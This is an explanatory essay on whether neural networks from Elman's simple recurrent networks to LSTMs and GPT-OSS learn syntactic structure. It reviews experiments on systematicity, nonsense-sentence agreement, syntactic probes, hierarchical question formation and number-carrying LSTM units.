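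| NP → N who V NP | |

Both grammars generate N V N followed by "who V N" any number of times, and nothing else. But they group the words of "boy chases girl who feeds cat who chases dog" differently:

- A: [boy chases [girl who feeds [cat who chases dog]]]
- B: [[[boy chases girl] who feeds cat] who chases dog]

In grammar A, "girl who feeds cat who chases dog" is a phrase, and each new clause lies deeper inside the sentence. In grammar B, those words don't form a phrase, because each new clause attaches to the whole sentence so far. The last clause is therefore the least deeply embedded.

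The same finite automaton accepts the sentences of both:

| State | Next word, and the state it leads to |
|---|---|
| Start | noun → Needs a verb |
| Needs a verb | verb → Needs an object |
| Needs an object | noun → Complete |
| Complete | "who" → Needs a verb, or the sentence ends |

Probabilities don't help either. Suppose that grammar A adds another relative clause with probability p each time it reaches NP, and grammar B uses its second rule with probability p each time it expands S. Under both grammars, a sentence then has exactly k relative clauses with probability

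pᵏ(1 − p)

If grammars A and B also assign the same probabilities to their nouns and verbs, each sentence has the same probability under both, so a network that predicts perfectly for one grammar also predicts perfectly for the other.

Linguists often identify phrases by substitution, but in the example this test supports the groupings of both grammars. We can replace "cat" with "cat who chases dog" and still have a sentence, as grammar A suggests. We can also replace "boy chases girl" with "boy chases girl who feeds cat", as grammar B suggests.

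The strings do determine some of the structure. In the full language, "feed" in "boys who Mary chases feed cats" has to agree with "boys", so any correct grammar must connect the two words across the relative clause. But agreement doesn't determine how words group into phrases. A grammar for "boys chase dogs" can make "chase" agree with "boys" whether it groups "chase" with "dogs" or with "boys".

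Grammar A also has the advantage of being simpler for the full language, where a relative clause can follow the subject as well as the object. One rule for noun phrases can cover both positions, while grammar B would need extra rules for subjects. But the network could have learned relative clauses separately in the two positions and still make the same predictions, so choosing between the grammars doesn't settle Davies's question about a common cause.

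### Elman's trajectories again

Hidden states can differ even when all future outputs are the same, so they might contain evidence about phrases that isn't in the strings. The best candidate for such evidence in Elman's 1991 network comes from the sentence "boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy". The trajectory moved further from its starting region with each relative clause, though no later word depends on this shift. Elman took the shift to encode the depth of embedding.

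That reading assumes something like grammar A, in which each clause is deeper than the one before. Under grammar B, the same shift would correspond to the number of clauses so far. The trajectory fits both equally well, so we can't infer from the shift which phrases the network represents, if any.

Elman also found that the network's internal states traced much the same shape during a relative clause whether the clause followed a subject or an object. This is better evidence of a single mechanism for both positions than anything in the strings. But two separately learned mechanisms might also produce similar shapes, since in both positions the network has to predict a verb and then an object.

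His results show structure that is syntactic in the weakest sense, since the states track grammatical categories and relations even in sentences the network had not seen. It is still unclear whether a shared mechanism produces these states, because he compared trajectories without changing any of the states.

### One task or several

The networks in both of Elman's language experiments had only one task, so we can't tell from them whether the structure they learned would be useful for another. Livet (1995), in *Connexionnisme et fonctionnalisme*, took a middle position in the debate with Fodor and Pylyshyn, holding that networks do show compositionality, but only within the context of their training.

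A small experiment in Elman's 1990 paper suggests how much the form of a task can affect the way a network solves it. Elman trained a network with two hidden units on a stream in which every third digit shows whether the two before it differ, the same kind of stream that Shai and colleagues later gave a transformer. After training, one unit was highly active when the digits stayed the same, and the other when they alternated. Elman reports that networks given both digits at once solve the problem differently, although the rule for the answer is the same.

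His network also applied this rule at every step, including those where the next digit was random and the rule didn't hold. It predicted every third digit correctly and the others only by chance.

For sentences, we could add a second task to Elman's 1991 language by asking, at the end of each sentence, whether the main subject was singular or plural. Component 2 of his network would no longer indicate this by then, but some other component might. If none did, the network could use its record of the subject to choose the verb, but not to answer a question that any speaker of the language could answer.

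## Which experiments can separate syntactic from task-specific structure?

An experimenter could keep the same sentences and change the task, for example by asking Elman's network about the subject of each sentence. Most experimenters have instead kept the task, usually word prediction, and chosen sentences on which a network that tracks grammatical relations should behave differently from one that relies on meaning, word order or familiar phrases.

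### Familiar words in new positions

In 1992 Robert Hadley argued that networks like Elman's were only weakly systematic, meaning that they could handle new sentences as long as every word had appeared in every position during training. A strongly systematic network can also use a word in a position where it never appeared in training. Chalmers's test with active and passive sentences required only weak systematicity.

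Elman replied with a simulation in *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure* (1998). His artificial language had 1,030 possible sentences, some much rarer than others. He trained a network on 1,000 randomly generated sentences in which "boy" was sometimes a subject but never an object. He then tested whether the network predicted "boy" after "girl talks to", where the grammar allows any human noun. After 1,000 and 5,000 training steps, it predicted "boy" much less than the other human nouns. After 10,000 steps, it treated "boy" as a possible object.

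Elman explains this by similarity. "Boy" is the subject of the same verbs as "girl" and "Bob", so the hidden states after these words become alike, and the network applies what it has learned about the others to "boy". This explains what the network predicts after "boy" better than it explains why the network predicts "boy" itself. That prediction depends on the weights into the output unit for "boy", which training adjusts according to that unit's own error. Each "girl talks to Bob" in the training set trains the unit to be less active after "talks to". The unit presumably became active there because the hidden state resembled states in which "boy" did come next, such as the one at the start of a sentence.

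With still more training on the same sentences, the network stopped predicting "boy" as an object. Elman regards this as reasonable. English speakers say "the ice disappeared" but not "she disappeared the ice", and learners have to infer from the absence of sentences like the second that some of them are not allowed. But the change makes the test hard to interpret, because the same network fails, passes and then fails again as training continues. A network can have a category of human nouns and still fail because it has learned from word prediction that "boy" is an exception.

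Better evidence for the category comes from 22 networks that Elman trained for the same length of time on sets of 20 to 5,000 sentences. Networks trained on larger sets performed better, even on six words that occurred equally often in every set. The networks must have learned about these words from how other words were used.

It is hard to control which positions a word has appeared in when a model learns from a large part of the internet. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, therefore withheld positions from their analysis rather than from the model's training. They approximated a language model's internal vector with the formula

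E = W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ is a vector for a word and rᵢ is a vector for its role, such as "subject". The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, and W and b convert the sum into a vector the same size as the model's. The researchers fitted the formula to sentences in which, for example, "scientist" was never the subject, then tested it on sentences in which it was. If a model had an unrelated code for each pair of word and role, the formula would have no basis for predicting the missing pair. The formula did substantially better than guessing on the vectors that language models compute at the full stop after a sentence.

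This shows that the language models combine words with positions in a regular way, but it isn't strong systematicity in Hadley's sense, because their training data certainly included "scientist" as a subject. The positions also need not be grammatical. When the sentences varied in structure, roles defined by a word's distance from the left and right ends of the sentence fitted the full-stop vectors much better than syntactic roles did.

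### Words the network has never received

Gary Marcus wrote in 1998 that current networks "cannot generalize outside the training space". Elman takes him to mean that they can't handle a new kind of input, and he grants the point. In the networks at issue, each word has its own input unit. Training changes the weight from input unit j to hidden unit i by

ΔUᵢⱼ = −η δᵢ xⱼ

where η is the learning rate, δᵢ is the error signal at the hidden unit and xⱼ is the input. If a word never occurs, xⱼ is always 0 and the weight keeps its random starting value. (Elman writes that such weights shrink towards zero, which would require an extra rule. Either way, the network learns nothing about the word.) On the output side, the word's unit learns only to stay off. So although Elman's earlier network grouped "zog" with "man", it had no way to predict "zog".

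Elman doesn't find this troubling. He compares it to an experiment in which cats that grew up without seeing horizontal stripes didn't develop neurons that respond to them. He adds that giving each word its own unit is a modeller's choice, and that a network in which each word was a pattern across many units formed similar clusters.

Elman and Marcus agree on what these networks do but disagree about what a new word is like. For Elman's networks, it is like a new colour they cannot perceive, whereas for a person it is usually a new arrangement of familiar sounds. Elman is right that the limit comes from the encoding, but Marcus's objection applies to networks with that encoding, including the one that learned about "boy".

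### Grammatical nonsense

A network could choose the right verb in "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark" because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. To remove such clues from meaning, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, replaced each noun, verb, adjective and adverb in real sentences with a random word of the same grammatical form. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The sentence structure, word endings and small words such as "the" and "for" stayed the same. At least three words came between the two words that had to agree.

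They trained LSTMs to predict words in Wikipedia text and checked whether the LSTMs gave the correct form of a word a higher probability than the form with the wrong grammatical number. The last column shows results for a simpler model that relies on counts of sequences of up to five words.

| Language | LSTM, real sentences | LSTM, nonsense | Word counts, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 92.1% | 85.5% | 52.8% |
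| English | 81.0% | 74.1% | 43.4% |
| Hebrew | 94.7% | 80.8% | 61.7% |
| Russian | 96.1% | 88.8% | 56.8% |

Nonsense sentences also make agreement harder for people. Italian speakers scored 94.5% on the real sentences and 88.4% on the nonsense ones, a drop about as large as the network's.

The English average comes from only 41 real sentences and two constructions, and it understates the effect in one of them. When nonsense sentences replaced the real ones, accuracy for a subject and verb with a clause between them fell from 89.6% to 68.7%. Word meanings therefore seem to have helped a good deal in this construction, which is the closest to "boy who boys chase chases boy" and the one that interests us most. For two verbs joined by a conjunction, accuracy rose from 67.5% to 82.5%, because some of the real sentences were ambiguous.

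Nonsense sentences can't rule out shortcuts that don't depend on meaning. A network that always made the verb agree with the first noun would do equally well whether or not the sentence made sense.

In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) applied the same idea to probes. They trained two kinds of probe on ordinary English to recover a sentence's grammatical tree from the vectors of the transformers BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Then they tested the probes on sentences with made-up words, like those in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky".

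One probe predicts which pairs of words the tree connects. The share of connections it found fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points, although on BERT it still beat the best baseline by 20.4 points. The other probe predicts how many steps apart two words are in the tree. Its lead over a baseline that ignores the words shrank by 53% for BERT and 77% for RoBERTa. For GPT-2, it did slightly worse than a rule that connects each word to its neighbour.

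The probes had evidently used meaning to find structure. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell don't conclude that the models lack syntax, because the probes were trained only on meaningful sentences and may themselves be at fault. Made-up words are also stranger inputs than the unusual combinations of real words that Gulordava and colleagues used, so some of the drop may be unrelated to meaning. Even a perfect score would prove little, because the probes recover trees without labels or directions. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees of this kind, compared with more than a billion when labels and directions are included.

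### Errors of grammar and errors of sense

We can also give a network sentences that are wrong in different ways and track its hidden states. Tabor and Hutchins (2000), in *Mapping the Syntax/Semantics Coastline*, trained a simple recurrent network on an artificial language much like Elman's first one and recorded its hidden states during correct sentences. For each test sentence, they measured the distance from the hidden state after the least expected word to the nearest recorded state.

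| Sentence | Verb before object | Verb after object |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| Wrong kind of noun for the verb | 0.176 | 0.288 |
| Object missing or not allowed | 0.360 | 0.625 |

Linguists count the second row as an error of meaning and the third as an error of syntax. Word prediction doesn't distinguish the two kinds of error, but these distances suggest that they can differ in degree. Tabor and Hutchins explain that syntactic rules cover larger classes of words, so training separates those classes more widely. A syntactic violation then leaves the network in a state between two distant regions.

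We can't classify a single sentence from the averages. In the first column, the two kinds of error differ by 0.184 on average, while the standard deviations are 0.206 and 0.266.

Their second network settles towards a stable state after each word, and they counted the steps this took. When correct sentences appeared as often as the grammar generates them, the mean was 71. It was 85 for errors of meaning (the wrong kind of noun), 123 for a missing or forbidden object, and 155 for errors in the order of nouns and verbs. But when rare correct sentences appeared as often as common ones, the mean for correct sentences was 84, not significantly different from the mean for errors of meaning. Settling time therefore reflects how familiar a sentence is as well as whether it is correct.

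In plots of the trajectories, the states after the first two kinds of error mostly lay on the same connected shape as those after correct sentences. Only word-order errors generally led to states outside it. So the network's states did show something like a difference of kind, but it was between two sorts of syntactic error. If the size of the word class is what matters, a semantic restriction on half the nouns would look more "syntactic" than a grammatical rule about three verbs.

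### Two rules that fit the same training data

To turn "your zebras that don't dance do chuckle" into a question, an English speaker moves "do", the auxiliary of the main clause. Moving the first auxiliary instead would give "don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?" In simpler sentences the two rules give the same result. In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) trained networks only on questions for which both rules work, then tested them on questions for which only the hierarchical rule, which moves the main clause's auxiliary, works.

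The preference for the hierarchical rule might be specific to this one task, so they added a second, in which the network had to put past-tense sentences into the present. In "My zebra by the yaks swam", the verb becomes "swims" if it agrees with its subject and "swim" if it agrees with the nearest noun. The training data again fit both rules. The table gives the median share of hierarchical answers over 100 networks of each type. Attention here lets a recurrent network use all its earlier hidden states while it produces the answer.

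| Network | Questions | Tense |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| GRU | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| GRU with attention by position | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Simple recurrent network with attention by content | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Tree-shaped network given the correct trees | 0.99 | 0.94 |

From the question task alone, we would have concluded that two of the recurrent networks had a general preference for hierarchy. The second task shows that their preference was specific to questions. Results also depended on the random initialization, with simple recurrent networks with content-based attention scoring anywhere from 0.17 to 0.90 on the question task.

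These results show which rule a network tends to learn when its training data fit both, but they are little evidence of what it can learn. When the training data included examples that distinguished the two rules, an ordinary GRU learned either one with at least 91% accuracy.

McCoy, Frank and Linzen suggested that human-like generalisation may require a network built around syntactic trees. Later work has weakened this suggestion. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) lists several other factors that researchers have found to encourage the hierarchical rule in language models, including the training objective, deeply nested sentences, and training that continues long after a network has fitted its data. Researchers still use the test. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) uses it to compare architectures on tasks that include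 German questions, and *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) adapts it to models that read a sentence and continue with the question.

Current language models can apply the hierarchical rules. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, scored above 96% on both tasks when McCoy, Soulos and colleagues gave it varied sentences, including some with relative clauses. But its training text contained many deciding examples, so we can't infer from these scores which rule it would have learned without them.

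### Changing the task or the language

If a network has learned that English is hierarchical, clear evidence of hierarchy in one task should help it in another. McCoy, Frank and Linzen trained GRUs on a question task and a tense task at once, leaving only one of them ambiguous. The share of hierarchical answers on the ambiguous task rose only from 0.01 to 0.09 for questions and from 0.04 to 0.17 for tense.

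The sentences in the two tasks may have been too different, since only the question task used "do" and "does". When McCoy, Frank and Linzen added these words to the tense task, its score rose to 0.99, while the question task's score stayed at 0.01. However, the question task also included sentences to copy unchanged, such as "my zebras by the yak do read", which directly show that the verb agrees with the subject. The networks probably learned agreement from those examples, and the researchers call this single success likely spurious.

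Yamaguchi and colleagues changed the language instead. They trained small transformers, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on text that included sentences like "dogs on the donkey play the cello", where agreeing with the nearest noun would give the wrong verb form. They then froze the transformer's layers and continued training on English text without such sentences. The control models' training text never included them. The table gives accuracy on English agreement, where chance is 50%.

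| First language | Control | With evidence | Gain | Gain with no shared tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 56.0% | 61.5% | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| German | 52.8% | 54.5% | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Russian | 51.1% | 52.1% | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Japanese | 51.2% | 51.8% | 0.5 | −0.3 |

For the last column, Yamaguchi and colleagues gave every token a new number in the second stage. In the English row, this keeps the grammar the same but makes every word new, as if Elman had replaced his whole vocabulary with words like "zog". The rule barely carried over, but the gain returned to 5.8 points when the two stages shared 1,000 tokens. The models' knowledge of agreement therefore seems to depend on familiar words, though even the best score in the table is so low that they had little knowledge of the rule to transfer. On a smaller test with natural sentences, only the gain from English to English was reliable.

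The structure that researchers find in a much larger model may depend on the task. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues fitted their formula to GPT-OSS while it worked on six tasks, and roles designed for each task always fitted best. For the three language tasks, these were syntactic roles, such as "adjective modifying the direct object". When models only read a sentence, however, roles based on position had fitted the full-stop vectors better. GPT-OSS might build syntactic roles mainly when a task calls for them, but the experiments also differed in that the reading experiment used only the vector at the full stop, while the task experiment used the vectors for all the words.

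Success on a second task wouldn't prove that a network uses the same states for both. To test this, an experimenter could find the change in the vectors that turns a singular subject into a plural one during the first task, then make the same change during the second. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues fitted a separate formula for each task, so their results don't show whether "subject" has the same vector in every task.

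### Units that carry number

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) looked for the mechanism of subject-verb agreement inside Gulordava and colleagues' English LSTM. They set each of its 1,300 hidden units to zero in turn. Zeroing most units made little difference, but two units were essential when another noun came between the subject and the verb.

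| Sentence type | Intact | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | little change |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | little change | 54.2% |

Unit 776 is needed for plural subjects and unit 988 for singular ones. An LSTM unit updates its memory C by the rule

Cₜ = fₜ Cₜ₋₁ + iₜ C̃ₜ

where C̃ₜ is the new content, and the gates fₜ and iₜ lie between 0 and 1. To protect the subject's number from the next noun, the unit has to keep f near 1 and i near 0 until the verb. The two units did roughly this.

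Another unit, 1150, may control the gates. It is active from the subject to the main verb, even when a relative clause with its own verb comes in between, and it has unusually strong connections that push f up and i down in both number units. Lakretz and colleagues conclude that the network uses real syntactic information, though the evidence for this last step is indirect. Removing a group of syntax-related units together reduced agreement accuracy, but removing 1150 alone did not reduce it to chance.

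The network handles short-distance agreement with ten other units, which encode the grammatical number of the latest noun. Removing them hurt agreement in easy sentences like "the boy greets the guy". Units 776 and 988 almost always encoded the right number even when the network predicted the wrong verb form, so the short-range units may cause many of its mistakes.

Structure in GPT-OSS isn't confined to a few places like this. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues edited the model's vectors by subtracting the term for a word in one role and adding the term for the same word in another. These edits could move a relative clause from the object to the subject, turning "the doctors helped the poet who praised the spy" into "the doctors who praised the spy helped the poet". In the present tense, "praises" also has to become "praise" to agree with "doctors". The model's output matched the edited structure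 95.8% of the time. Edits that respected word order but ignored sentence structure mostly failed, and so did many edits limited to the vectors of the words that moved.

### A verdict on subject number

The English LSTM is a good case to judge because both Gulordava and colleagues and Lakretz and colleagues tested it. Neither group controlled which positions the nouns had appeared in during training, so we don't know whether the network is strongly systematic. Distances like those of Tabor and Hutchins wouldn't help, because they would show that a wrong verb is unexpected but not what the network had stored about the subject.

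The nonsense sentences show that the network doesn't depend entirely on which nouns usually go with which verbs. It also doesn't just follow the nearest noun, or it would get "the boys near the car greet" wrong every time. But the subject of that sentence is also its first noun, so the network could get it right by following the first noun. "Near the cars the boy by the trucks greets the guy" would be a better test, because the subject is singular while the first noun and the nearest noun are both plural. The behaviour of unit 1150 during relative clauses suggests that the network would often get it right.

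Units 776 and 988 play the same role whichever noun is the subject, which is the kind of common cause that Davies asked for. But they do so only when the subject is far from the verb. Over short distances, the network also relies on units that track the most recent noun, whether or not it is the subject.

On this evidence, the network's long-distance tracking is syntactic in that it follows a grammatical relation, and a shared mechanism carries it out. But the tracking may have no purpose besides choosing the verb. Unit 1150 switches off right after the main verb, and its connections then let the number units take in new information, as we would expect if the memory existed only for choosing the verb.

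The sentence "The boys near the car greeted themselves" could show whether unit 776 stores the subject's number or only the upcoming verb form. "Greeted" has the same form for singular and plural subjects, so the network has to remember the number from "boys" to predict "themselves". An experimenter could set unit 776 to zero and check whether the network still gives "themselves" a higher probability than "himself". If it doesn't, the unit stores the subject's number, and the network uses it for both verbs and reflexive pronouns. If it does, the network must also store the number somewhere else, and unit 776 may only record which verb form comes next.
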